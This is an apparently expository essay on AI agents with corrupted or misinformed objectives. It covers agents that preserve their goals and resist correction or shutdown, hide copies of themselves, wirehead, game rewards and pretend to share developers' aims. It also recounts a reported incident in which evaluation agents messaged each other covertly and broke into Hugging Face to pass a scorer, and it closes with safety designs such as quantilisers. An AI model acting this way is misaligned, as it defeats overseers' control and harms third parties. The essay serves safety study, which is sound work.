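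Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a special case that designers could use on purpose. Suppose an agent cannot influence whether a coin lands heads. If it is certain of tails, it will bet on tails at any odds. It will do the same if it knows the coin is fair but receives a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, whatever it bets, because only the tails outcome then affects which bet is better. In general, if an agent cannot influence an event, acting as if the event were impossible is equivalent to maximising a reward that is constant whenever the event occurs.

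The general equivalence is limited because the new utility may depend on the action as well as the outcome. If the robot is wrong about its error rate when it works fast but right when it works slowly, the equivalent utility of a correct tray is 1.98 if the robot filled it fast and 1 if it filled it slowly. A utility that can depend on actions can be made to fit any behaviour. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that every policy is optimal for a utility that assigns the highest value to following that policy. So the equivalence does not mean that every misinformed agent has a strange but stable goal.

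An engineer can often tell the two kinds of accident apart by correcting the robot's information and watching what it does next, because new evidence can correct a model but not a utility. If the wards send back a list of wrong trays, the misinformed robot stops, while the careless one carries on. This test fails for the house robot in the shower because the evidence needed to correct the error comes from the same faulty sensor.

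### Why an agent protects its present utility

The careless robot also has a reason to prevent repairs to its utility. Suppose that it maximises full trays and fills 40 an hour. If a technician makes it check prescriptions, it will fill 25, all of them correct. By the standard it uses now, the change costs 15 trays an hour, and the robot would accept any smaller loss to prevent it. (The figures are invented.) In general, if a future version of the agent will have the same abilities, then

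E[Û | it maximises Û] ≥ E[Û | it maximises something else]

because no policy can score higher by Û than the one that maximises it. The agent does not need any attachment to its utility for its own sake. It keeps it as a means to an end.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems would tend to preserve their goals for this reason. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) formalizes the argument with an agent that can modify itself but chooses not to change its utility. Everitt, Filan and colleagues strengthened the result by proving that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, whereas Hibbard had shown only that one such policy exists. Their agent needs no penalty for self-modification, so it can still make its code faster.

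The inequality holds for both correct and corrupted utilities. If an intruder makes a robot with the right objective maximise full trays instead, the result is worse by the robot's original objective, so the robot has a reason to guard its code and report the intrusion. But a robot whose objective is already corrupted has the same reason to resist correction. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they specified its initial utility wrongly and try to change it. An agent therefore has a reason to protect whichever utility it holds when it becomes able to predict and prevent changes.

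Designers who expect to make mistakes might want the agent to keep learning what they value. But if the agent judges its plans by its current estimate of the true utility, it may remove its own ability to learn, because a future version with a different estimate would pursue something else. If it judges them by its future estimate, it has a reason to steer that estimate towards an easy goal, as the chess agent did. Everitt and Hutter designed their restriction on the agent's actions to avoid both problems.

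Agents tend to preserve their goals, but hedonistic and ignorant agents do not. Even a realistic agent would accept a change to its objective that serves its present utility. The pharmacy robot, for instance, might accept a small change in exchange for a second arm. The theorem also assumes that the agent optimises perfectly, unlike the agents studied by Tětek and colleagues, which deteriorate as they modify themselves.

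### Agents that feed themselves reward

An agent that protects its utility may still tamper with what that utility measures. A realistic chess agent whose utility is the reward it receives won't rewrite that utility, but it may take control of the wire that delivers the reward, a behavior researchers call wireheading.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this corruption with a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent replace its sensory inputs with anything it likes. A reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. It does so even if it isn't sure the box works, as long as the probability p that it works is high enough. Let r be the average reward the agent could earn honestly if the box works. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent could earn the maximum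 reward honestly when the box doesn't work. The agent therefore uses the box whenever p exceeds 1/(2 − r), and possibly at lower values. If r is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

This might be a harmless form of corruption. Once the house robot has its maximum reward in the shower, it has no reason to do anything in the rest of the house. The dishes stay dirty, as they would have if the family had never bought the robot, and the true utility remains near the default value. The robot only has to change its own input to raise its score, unlike an agent with a wrong proxy, such as the count of full trays, which has to change the world.

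Ring and Orseau reply that the agent still has something to lose. In a second model, the environment can overwrite the agent's program. They consider a simple case in which the agent either keeps its original program or turns into one that always does the same thing and sets the box to report nothing. The original agent then receives a reward of 1 at exactly the steps where its program is intact. This gives it the same objective as an agent whose only task is to survive, so both have the same best policy. Ring and Orseau present this as an argument about a special case, not a general theorem.

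How much such an agent would do to survive depends partly on how far ahead it looks. As an invented example, suppose that it receives a reward of 1 each day and has a 1 per cent daily chance of being switched off permanently, which it could reduce to 0.1 per cent by hiding a copy of itself. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, hiding the copy raises its expected discounted total only from about 9.2 to 9.9, so it would make little effort to do so. With a discount factor of 0.999, the total rises from about 91 to 500, so the agent would go to considerable trouble to hide the copy, and people who wanted to switch it off would be obstacles to its goal.

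Whether the agent cares about being shut down also depends on what exactly it values. If its utility has become 1 for every possible future, including those in which it no longer runs, it has no reason to care whether people shut it down. Everitt, Filan and colleagues mention this more benign outcome but leave open when it would occur. An agent that has to be running to collect its reward does have a reason to avoid being shut down.

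An agent that has deluded itself may also be bad at defending itself. In Ring and Orseau's special case, the reinforcement-learning agent replaces only its reward and still sees the world accurately, so it can recognise a threat. They also consider an agent that earns utility by predicting its inputs, and so has to replace all its inputs with predictable ones. This agent cannot see anyone coming to switch it off. To watch for danger, it would have to observe the real world again and accept the resulting prediction errors.

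## Real systems: does competence survive a corrupted objective?

A corrupted utility does the most harm when the rest of the agent still works. We can stipulate this for an invented pharmacy robot, but in a real AI system the utility may not be so separate from the agent's skills. A neural network spreads what it has learned over millions or billions of numbers, and no single one of them is the utility. A fault that changes the network's goals may therefore also change how well it reads, plans or moves. If goals and skills always failed together, a badly corrupted agent would write gibberish or fall over, and the outcome would usually stay near the default.

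This objection is most convincing for damage to a finished network. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) simulates such damage by flipping two bits in one randomly chosen number in a language model, while the agent's tools and control software keep working. The model uses the faulty number throughout the task, both to set goals and to plan how to reach them.

During training, by contrast, developers usually keep the objective outside the network, as a formula or a second model that scores the results. The network learns from this objective, so an error in it could spoil the network's aims, its skills or both.

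### A flipped sign in GPT-2

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people liked. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe one task in which the model had to continue an excerpt from a book in a positive and happy tone. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The researchers then trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning to maximise

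R = r − β log(π/ρ)

where r is the reward model's score for a continuation, π is the probability that the model in training gives to it, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it. The second term is the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, and β sets its strength. This worked well. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88 per cent of cases.

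A change to the code then introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. They don't write out the resulting formula, but their description fits two flips that cancelled out. Flipping the whole of R turns the penalty into a bonus for unnatural text. A second flip, of the penalty alone, turns it back into a penalty:

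−r − β log(π/ρ)

This objective trained the model to produce the lowest-rated text that still resembled ordinary writing. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues call the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

An invented example shows how much the second flip mattered. Suppose the original model writes a neutral continuation 89.9 per cent of the time (reward score 0), a cheerful one 10 per cent of the time (score 2), an explicit one 0.1 per cent of the time (score −4) and gibberish once in a billion times (score 0), and β is 0.5.

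| Objective | What the best policy writes |
|---|---|
| As intended | Cheerful text 86 per cent of the time |
| Reward reversed, penalty intact | Explicit text 77 per cent of the time |
| Reward and penalty both reversed | Only gibberish |

If the objection is right, we should see the result in the last row, where the writing fails along with the objective. The middle row matches what happened at OpenAI.

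The model kept its skill because part of its objective survived. The reward model scored only the mood of a text, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, even training on the correct reward produced strings of pleasant words such as "easily easily easily". The case therefore shows that a reversed objective and fluent writing can occur together, but not that they usually do. Ziegler and colleagues had expected a flipped reward to produce incoherent text.

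The damage was small because nobody was using the model. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only once training had finished. Without the run, OpenAI would have saved some computing time and labelling costs. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that lets Toyota's factory workers stop the production line. Designers have also proposed ways to keep an objective far from its opposite, so that a single error cannot reverse it.

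"Maximally bad" also means bad only by the standard the reward model had learned. The reward model had learned which continuations labellers disliked in a writing exercise, so reversing it could only produce more of those. It had no representation of, say, persuasive but deadly medical advice.

### Running past the coin

The GPT-2 bug changed an objective that had been correct. An agent can also learn a wrong goal from a correct reward, like a pharmacy robot that learns to take the vial at the front of the shelf. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They contrast it with a failure of capability generalisation, in which an agent can no longer do anything sensible in unfamiliar surroundings.

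Langosco and colleagues' best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

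The agents were capable of learning the intended goal. Agents trained with the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of levels went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same result. It also found that agents could find the coin anywhere in the level after training with it at varying positions in only the last fifth.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Their agents touched it slightly more often than that. *CoinRun* (2023), which trained agents on 100,000 levels, also found a small advantage of 3.63 per cent over its own baseline. It suggests, plausibly, that a trained agent survives longer because it avoids lava and monsters and doesn't get stuck. The agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past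 it.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to find the goal inside a network. The training method uses two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and whether the coin was visible made no significant difference to them. An engineer might naturally look for an optimised utility in the critic, and would then have predicted that the actor would stop at the wall even if it could pass through. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through in all 114 cases in which it got that far.

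So the objection is right that the network held no single utility, but the agent was still competent and had a recognisable aim. Langosco and colleagues propose identifying such aims from behaviour, by asking whether an agent's path is more likely to come from something that pursues one of a range of possible goals or from an arbitrary rule for moving about. In a small grid world, their method gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that the path of an agent that went to the goal's old location was goal-directed, compared with about 7 per cent for an agent that got stuck. However, the method needs a prior over possible goals, and the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments.

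CoinRun shows that an agent can stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal, but it cannot test whether such an agent does worse than no agent. An agent that stands still scores 0, and so does one that runs past the coin. Nothing in the game carries a negative reward, so no goal can push the score below that default. Another experiment in the same paper has a similar limit. Agents were rewarded for opening chests and learned to collect keys in levels where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they went out of their way to collect all of them, although only half were useful. This wasted time but did no other damage. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad states, but they support this with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omission theorem, not their own games.

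### Language models after narrow training

Current language models can fail in a way that is harder to classify. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as broad but uneven misalignment that appears after a developer fine-tunes a model on narrow data. The best-known example of such data is insecure code. Some models trained on it also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

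Many studies use questions and a scoring method that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how well it fits human values) and for coherence. An answer counts as emergently misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that the coherence threshold keeps gibberish and refusals out of the count. But if a model's skills failed along with its goals, we would expect gibberish, so the number of incoherent answers matters too.

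*Position* (2026) reports enough to work this out for two models, one fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences and the other on a taste for things like toilet humour. Each model gave 1,200 answers, 150 to each of eight questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Not coherent enough to count | Coherent | Coherent and misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences | 282 | 918 | 54 (5.88 per cent of coherent answers) |
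| Scatological preferences | 161 | 1,039 | 47 (4.52 per cent of coherent answers) |

In both cases, answers that failed the coherence test were several times as common as coherent harmful ones. The objection therefore has some merit, although the figures alone do not show how much of the incoherence came from the fine-tuning. But loss of skill cannot explain the 54 and 47 harmful answers, because the judge found them coherent.

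These models probably had not acquired a harmful goal. Neither dataset was malicious, yet the rates of misaligned answers are close to the 4.01 per cent that other researchers measured after fine-tuning on misaligned code. *Position* concludes that a shift to different but harmless data can cause the effect on its own. If so, a rate of a few per cent after training on harmful data is weak evidence that the model has learned to aim for harm. About 95 per cent of the coherent answers did not count as misaligned, and an agent steadily pursuing a bad goal would presumably give misaligned answers more often.

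The effect also depends on the model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses a stricter definition of emergent misalignment, which excludes harmful answers on the subject of the fine-tuning data. If a model was trained on risky financial advice, for example, a reckless answer about making quick money doesn't count. The paper notes that in two model families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, insecure code produces emergent misalignment only in the versions specialised for programming. Perhaps a model has to understand the code fairly well before it can generalise from it, in which case skill is a precondition for this kind of corruption.

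Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that fine-tuning partly brings out tendencies that vary from question to question, instead of installing one new objective. But fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity in moderately to highly similar ways on the training data and the test questions, so the broad misbehaviour may have the same source as the narrow behaviour the model was trained on.

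Whether such a model is worse than no model depends on how bad its harmful answers are. Suppose that, for the model trained on aesthetic preferences, an incoherent answer is worth 0, the same as no answer, and each of the 864 coherent answers that aren't harmful is worth 1. The model is then worse than no model only if the average harm from its 54 harmful answers is greater than 864/54 = 16. That is easily possible if the user follows dangerous medical advice, and much less likely if the harmful answer is a rude opinion. The published rates count harmful answers but don't estimate how much harm they do, so they aren't enough to determine whether the model is worse than no model.

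Reward hacking in training can also lead to broader misalignment, as Anthropic reported in 2025. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how this might happen. A model first learns a shortcut that works on one task. If training keeps rewarding shortcuts, the model may learn the more general habit of doing whatever the evaluator rewards, and apply it to new tasks. In some cases it may also learn to behave differently depending on how it expects the evaluator to respond, for example by pretending to share its developers' aims. Each step requires more skill than the last, so this route to corruption would tend to produce competent agents.

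### Steady errors and erratic ones

A wrong goal should cause the same kind of mistake repeatedly, while damaged competence might cause mistakes that vary between attempts. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use this difference to study how capable models fail. They run a model on the same task many times and divide its error into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. They call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

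For example, suppose two robot arms are each meant to put a cup down on a mark. The first always puts it 3 centimetres to the left. The second also misses by 3 centimetres, but to the left half the time and to the right the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9 square centimetres. The first arm's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0, and the second arm's is all variance, so its incoherence is 1. Only the first arm behaves as if it were aiming for the wrong spot.

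Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rises with model size in some experiments but not in others, so making models larger probably won't eliminate it. They expect that future AI systems will sometimes misbehave unpredictably and cause the equivalent of industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If so, the objection would be largely right in practice. An erratic agent resembles somebody entering random codes at the dam from the first section. It is nearly harmless where most mistakes are harmless, but it would not be in a chemical works.

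The measure is limited evidence about an agent's goals. An agent that pursues a high score by any means may use a different trick on each attempt, so its results may vary widely while its goal stays the same. Hägele and colleagues accept that wrong objectives matter, and say their findings increase the relative importance of work on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

### The Hugging Face incident

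In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents pursued an unintended aim for several days. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the tests without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

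Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. An agent given an impossible task should fail it, but many kept looking for a way to pass. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents got into parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

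These agents were still skilled. They found and exploited previously unknown weaknesses, divided the work among themselves, and reached results that none could have reached alone. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but, according to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board, so the activity was closely tied to the agents' pursuit of a passing score.

OpenAI intended the score to measure whether a model could find and exploit a weakness by itself, but the agents came to pursue the score by any route. OpenAI describes agents that were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the automatic scorer worked. In both accounts, harm to Hugging Face was a side effect. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, said in Fortune (2026) that the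 agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This is how an agent with a flawed proxy behaves, and it is very different from how the GPT-2 model behaved with a reversed objective.

Training had encouraged this. In one earlier task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test from outside but not see. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. OpenAI found that both cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common over the training runs that led to the models in the incident. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the reward was corrupt in the states where the agent had cheated, and reinforcement learning taught the agents to seek out such states.

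A false belief then made matters worse. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags for their tasks. They could have submitted these, but they thought the scorer would read their records to check how they had obtained the flags. METR understands that OpenAI never implemented this check. Better-informed agents with the same objective could have cheated without touching Hugging Face. At the reservoir, a damaged pump protected people from an agent with the wrong goal, but here the agents' false belief led them to a much more harmful plan.

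The incident also shows that an agent's objective can lie partly outside its network. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym tasks. With the instructions and control software of the public ChatGPT product, the rate of such attacks could fall more than a hundredfold. A change outside the network can therefore greatly affect what the whole system tends to bring about.

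In this case it is unusually clear what would have happened without the agents, because nobody depended on their work. If OpenAI had never started them, or if they had done nothing, Hugging Face would have had no intrusion to deal with. OpenAI would have had no test results, but it would also have avoided an outage of its internal software service, the investigation and the decision to shut down the model that drove the attack. The company did learn about serious weaknesses in its own security, but only by accident, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be harmed for it. Hugging Face, at least, was clearly worse off than it would have been without the agents.

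The evidence is limited because METR analysed only agents that joined the message board, a small fraction of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records to examine and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that the report explicitly notes every removal that was important to its conclusions.

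### Measuring harm against no agent

Most cheating by AI systems is much less dramatic. According to OpenAI, the vast majority of the cases it sees involve finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a file. Developers want some shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable ones from cheating during training. A model that looks up the answer to a test question makes the test useless but otherwise leaves the world unchanged. Measured against the default value, the harm is closer to that of a broken sensor than to a catastrophe.

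It is hard to say how often real systems do worse than no system, because researchers rarely study this. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that theoretical work often compares an agent with the best possible one, a comparison that cannot distinguish a disappointing agent from a harmful one. They call an agent detrimental if it achieves less than the baseline value, their term for the default value when nobody deploys the agent.

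An agent can be detrimental without being catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. To measure the degree of harm, Marklund and colleagues introduce a second reference point, the orthogonal value, which is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. It corresponds roughly to a world without the benefits of everything people have built. Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline is 90 and the orthogonal value is 10. An agent that achieves 88 has destroyed 2 of the 80 points between them, or 2.5 per cent. The Hugging Face incident was worse than a broken vase, but the harm would be tiny on a scale that ends with the loss of civilisation's benefits.

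An experiment with computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and clicking, comes closer to a comparison with doing nothing. *SEAM* (2026) gives agents tasks in which doing the job would cause harm that the user's instruction doesn't mention, and pairs these with harmless versions. The open-weight and flagship configurations completed 91.8 to 99.6 per cent of the harmless tasks, so they could clearly operate the software. They also carried out the harmful action in 70.9 to 91.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks when they acted without reasoning first, and in 17.5 to 51.9 per cent when they reasoned. Stopping would have left things as they were, so if the harm outweighs the benefit of finishing the task, each harmful run had a worse outcome than doing nothing.

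Nobody had corrupted these agents' objectives. When the instruction included one sentence about the danger, the rate of harmful actions fell to between 1.1 and 22 per cent for every general-purpose model. So the agents could avoid the harm, and usually did once the user had mentioned it. The case resembles a proxy that omits something people value, except that more thinking reduced the harm. Extra thought helps an agent that cares somewhat about the omitted quantity but has overlooked it, whereas it would only help an agent whose objective leaves the quantity out entirely to find better ways to sacrifice it.

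The same experiment shows why a low rate of harm can be misleading. Proprietary models did far less damage, but they also completed less of the work. Claude Opus 5 stopped on 23.8 to 32.5 per cent of the harmless tasks. GPT-6.1-sol, at a high level of effort, caused harm in only 0.2 per cent of the dangerous tasks, but in 93 per cent of them it looped until it ran out of steps. *SEAM* attributes its low score to a failure to finish. An agent that makes no progress ends up at the default whatever its objective, so researchers who measure only harm could mistake incompetence for a good objective.

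Studies of broken tools use a different baseline. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduces faults into the tools of language-model agents. Some faults are easy to recognize, such as a message that a tool is unavailable. The agent has to infer others, such as a result that looks normal but is wrong. These two kinds correspond closely to known and unnoticed faults. The paper compares each agent with faulty tools to one whose tools all work, which measures how much usefulness the agent loses but not whether people would have been better off without it.

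A direct test of the contrast would damage a system's objective and, separately, its senses, and compare both results with having no agent. The closest existing experiments at first seem to contradict the claim. They are in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything itself. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) added random errors to the recorded observations, actions, rewards and effects of actions, and found that errors in the observations and effects lowered the performance of leading algorithms most. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) likewise found, using simulated walking and hopping bodies, that false records of the effects of actions lowered performance more than false rewards did, even at a smaller level of corruption.

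Part of the explanation is that random errors in a reward largely cancel out. If a good action is worth 1 and a poor one 0.5, and each recorded reward is off by 1 in a random direction, then the average over 10,000 recordings is typically off by about 0.01. The agent still learns which action is better, so its optimised utility stays close to the true one. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) multiplied its random reward errors by 30 because the algorithms could cope with smaller ones. Averaging would not help the house robot in the shower, because its error is the same every time.

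This cannot be the whole explanation, since the experiments with simulated bodies also included errors chosen to do as much damage as possible. False records of the effects of actions prevent an agent from learning any skill. A simulated body that never learns to walk does no worse than one that was never switched on. The experiments count this as a severe failure because they measure the drop from normal performance, but the outcome is close to the default.

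Behaviour cloning, a simple method in these experiments, copies the recorded actions and ignores the rewards, so corrupted rewards can't mislead it. Random corruption lowered its performance by only 0.4 per cent on average. But according to *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, ignoring the rewards also makes the agent perform less well, because it doesn't consider what future rewards its actions will bring.

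## Designs that keep outcomes from falling below the default

Behaviour cloning is unaffected by the reward, whether good or corrupted, while a maximiser can gain or lose the most from it. Several designs lie between these extremes, letting an agent improve on what people would do by themselves but limiting how far it can depart from that. Their default value is usually what people would achieve by carrying on as before.

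### Quantilisers

A quantiliser starts from a trusted base policy, such as a human's usual behaviour. It ranks everything the base policy might do by the optimised utility, keeps the best-scoring fraction φ, and picks at random from this fraction, with the same relative frequencies as the base policy. If φ is 1, the quantiliser imitates the base policy. As φ shrinks, it approaches a maximiser limited to things the base policy might do.

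Suppose the base policy causes corruption with probability ε. Discarding everything outside the top fraction makes each remaining action 1/φ times as likely as before, so

probability of corruption ≤ ε/φ

If the base policy causes corruption 1 per cent of the time and the agent samples from the top fifth, the agent's chance of causing corruption is at most 0.01/0.2, or 5 per cent. The agent reaches this limit if its objective ranks every corrupting action at the top. The limit holds for any objective because the proof makes no assumption about the objective.

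An invented example shows a drawback of this protection. Ninety-nine per cent of the plans a person might carry out are honest, with true utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1 per cent corrupt the agent's score and have a true utility of −5. The agent scores the honest plans correctly but ranks the corrupting ones above all of them.

| Fraction φ | Probability of corruption | Average true utility |
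|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base policy) | 1 per cent | 0.45 |
| 1/2 | 2 per cent | 0.64 |
| 1/5 | 5 per cent | 0.61 |
| 1/20 | 20 per cent | −0.22 |
| 1/100 | 100 per cent | −5 |

Mild selection does better than the person, but strong selection is disastrous. The right fraction to sample from depends on how bad corruption is, which designers may not know. If the corrupting plans were worth −100, even sampling from the top half would lower the average from about −0.5 to −1.3.

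The limit also applies to each choice separately. An agent that samples from the top fifth in ten successive decisions can make a particular sequence of actions 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, times as likely. A harmful sequence that the person would have taken once in 10 million attempts could then become almost certain. Sampling once from complete ten-step plans keeps the factor at 5, but the agent must then commit to a whole plan in advance.

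### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy proposes a requirement that she calls the Hippocratic principle. An AI should not make things worse than they would be if the user handled them alone, judged by the user's own beliefs. In symbols, the following must hold for every event T at which somebody might stop and measure the result:

E over υ ∼ ζ of (E[V_υ(T) | user] − E[V_υ(T) | AI])₊ ≤ η

Here υ is one way the world and the user's preferences might be, ζ is the AI's prior over these possibilities, and V_υ(T) is the value to the user of the state reached at T. The small plus sign means that a negative difference counts as 0, and η is a small tolerance. In words, the AI's average shortfall compared with the user working alone must be close to zero.

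Because of the plus sign, a gain in one world cannot make up for a loss in another. Suppose two worlds are equally likely and the user alone would achieve 60 in both. An AI that achieves 90 in one and 50 in the other averages 70, which is more than the user's 60. But its average shortfall is (0 + 10)/2 = 5, so it violates the principle unless η is at least 5.

An AI could satisfy the principle by leaving every action to the user, so Kosoy treats the principle as a constraint on an agent that otherwise maximises its estimate of the user's utility. She also argues that, for a designer who has such an AI, running it is at least as good as continuing to think about better designs, because by the designer's own beliefs the AI does no worse than the designer would alone.

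### Steering in short manoeuvres

Kosoy sketches a protocol that would meet this requirement. The user and the AI share one output channel, such as a keyboard, so each can take any action that the other can. At every step the user reports a timeline, which gives the probability that her task will have succeeded or failed by any future date if she carries on alone. At first the AI leaves most steps to her. By watching, it learns what she tends to do and how she later rates her prospects.

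The AI could then choose the actions that lead to the most optimistic reports. But some actions raise her optimism by damaging her judgement, for example if she takes a drug that makes her cheerful and incompetent. Kosoy counts any such corruption as failing the task.

Quantilising over the whole task gives no protection if the task is hard. Since corruption counts as failure, the user's estimate of her chance of failure is an upper limit on the probability that she will be corrupted. If she puts that chance at 90 per cent, ε could be as high as 0.9, and the limit ε/φ is then below 1 only if the agent keeps more than nine-tenths of her behaviour.

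However, somebody who expects to fail eventually may not expect to fail soon. Suppose the user gives herself a 10 per cent chance of eventual success and only a 0.1 per cent chance of failing within the next hour. The AI samples from the top tenth of what she might do in that hour and then hands control back. The probability of corruption is at most 0.1/0.1, or 1 per cent, so her next report is almost certainly honest. If the honest hours in that tenth leave her with a 12 per cent chance on average, her real chance is at least 0.99 × 12, or about 11.9 per cent. The AI can then repeat the manoeuvre. Ten manoeuvres that each helped by the same factor would raise her chance from 10 to about 56 per cent. (The figures are invented.)

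Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, works through a similar case in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*. His AI draws five samples from what the user might do in the next hour and picks the one it expects to leave her most optimistic. The AI might have seen her survive a round of Russian roulette and concluded that the game is safe. A maximiser, which isn't limited to those samples, could then make her play every hour. If she would play in at most one hour in a hundred on her own, the chance that any of the five samples includes a game is at most 5 per cent. When none of them does, the AI probably does much better than she would.

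The protocol assumes that the user judges her short-term risks accurately and that no disaster is imminent. Kosoy offers it only as a proof that an AI could satisfy the principle and still help the user, and notes that better strategies may exist.

Critics have raised two further objections. The first is that small steps might add up to a distant goal the user would have rejected. Kosoy replies that during each manoeuvre the AI has no distant goal and only tries to improve the user's assessment at the end of it. This answers the objection, but the protocol then depends entirely on those assessments. The second is that people often misjudge good moves. Chess programs win partly with moves that look bad to humans, and an AI that had to earn a good assessment every few moves would avoid many of them. Kosoy accepts that such an AI would play much better than its user but worse than an unconstrained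 program. A company that adopted the protocol might therefore lose out to competitors that did not.

### Corrupt states and delegation

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent cannot tell from its rewards alone which of them are corrupt. Kosoy's earlier work gives the agent another source of information, an adviser to whom it can hand over any decision. She treats a corrupt state, in which the reward no longer matches the intended one, as a trap. In each of the agent's hypotheses about the world, the designers replace the corrupt states with an inescapable state that gives no reward. The agent still does not know which hypothesis is true, so it needs the adviser's help to find out.

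The house robot's reward sensor may short-circuit in the shower. The kitchen gives a reward of 0.6 per step, the shower appears to give 1, and the robot discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. Staying in the kitchen is worth 60. Staying in the shower is worth 100 if its reward is genuine and 0 if it is corrupt. A robot that thinks the shower's reward is 70 per cent likely to be genuine values the shower at 70, so it would go there if it had to decide alone.

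But the robot cannot undo this decision, so it delegates. Suppose the adviser never enters a corrupt state and takes the best action at least one time in ten. If the adviser makes 30 decisions without sending the robot into the shower, the probability that the reward is genuine falls to about 9 per cent, and the value of the shower falls to 9. The robot can now stay in the kitchen without asking again. (The figures are invented.)

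The adviser must avoid corrupt states, because otherwise the agent might copy its mistakes. The adviser must also sometimes take the best action, because otherwise the agent could infer nothing from an action's absence from the record. This design takes up the adviser's time. It also rules out any good action that the adviser would never take, because, as Byrnes explains, the agent restricts itself to actions that it is fairly confident the adviser could take in the same situation.

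Even so, the agent can sometimes succeed where the adviser would almost certainly fail. In one of Kosoy's examples, preventing a catastrophe requires the right plan, which is a string of n binary choices, and the catastrophe has probability n⁻⁵ of striking at each moment. The adviser can recognise the right plan once it is complete, but she assembles plans at random, so finding it takes her on the order of 2ⁿ moments. For n = 30 that is about a billion moments, with a risk of about 1 in 24 million at each, so the catastrophe almost certainly comes first. An agent with a short list of candidate plans can assemble each one and ask the adviser whether to carry it out. Kosoy proves that the probability of catastrophe with such an agent approaches zero as n grows, though slowly.

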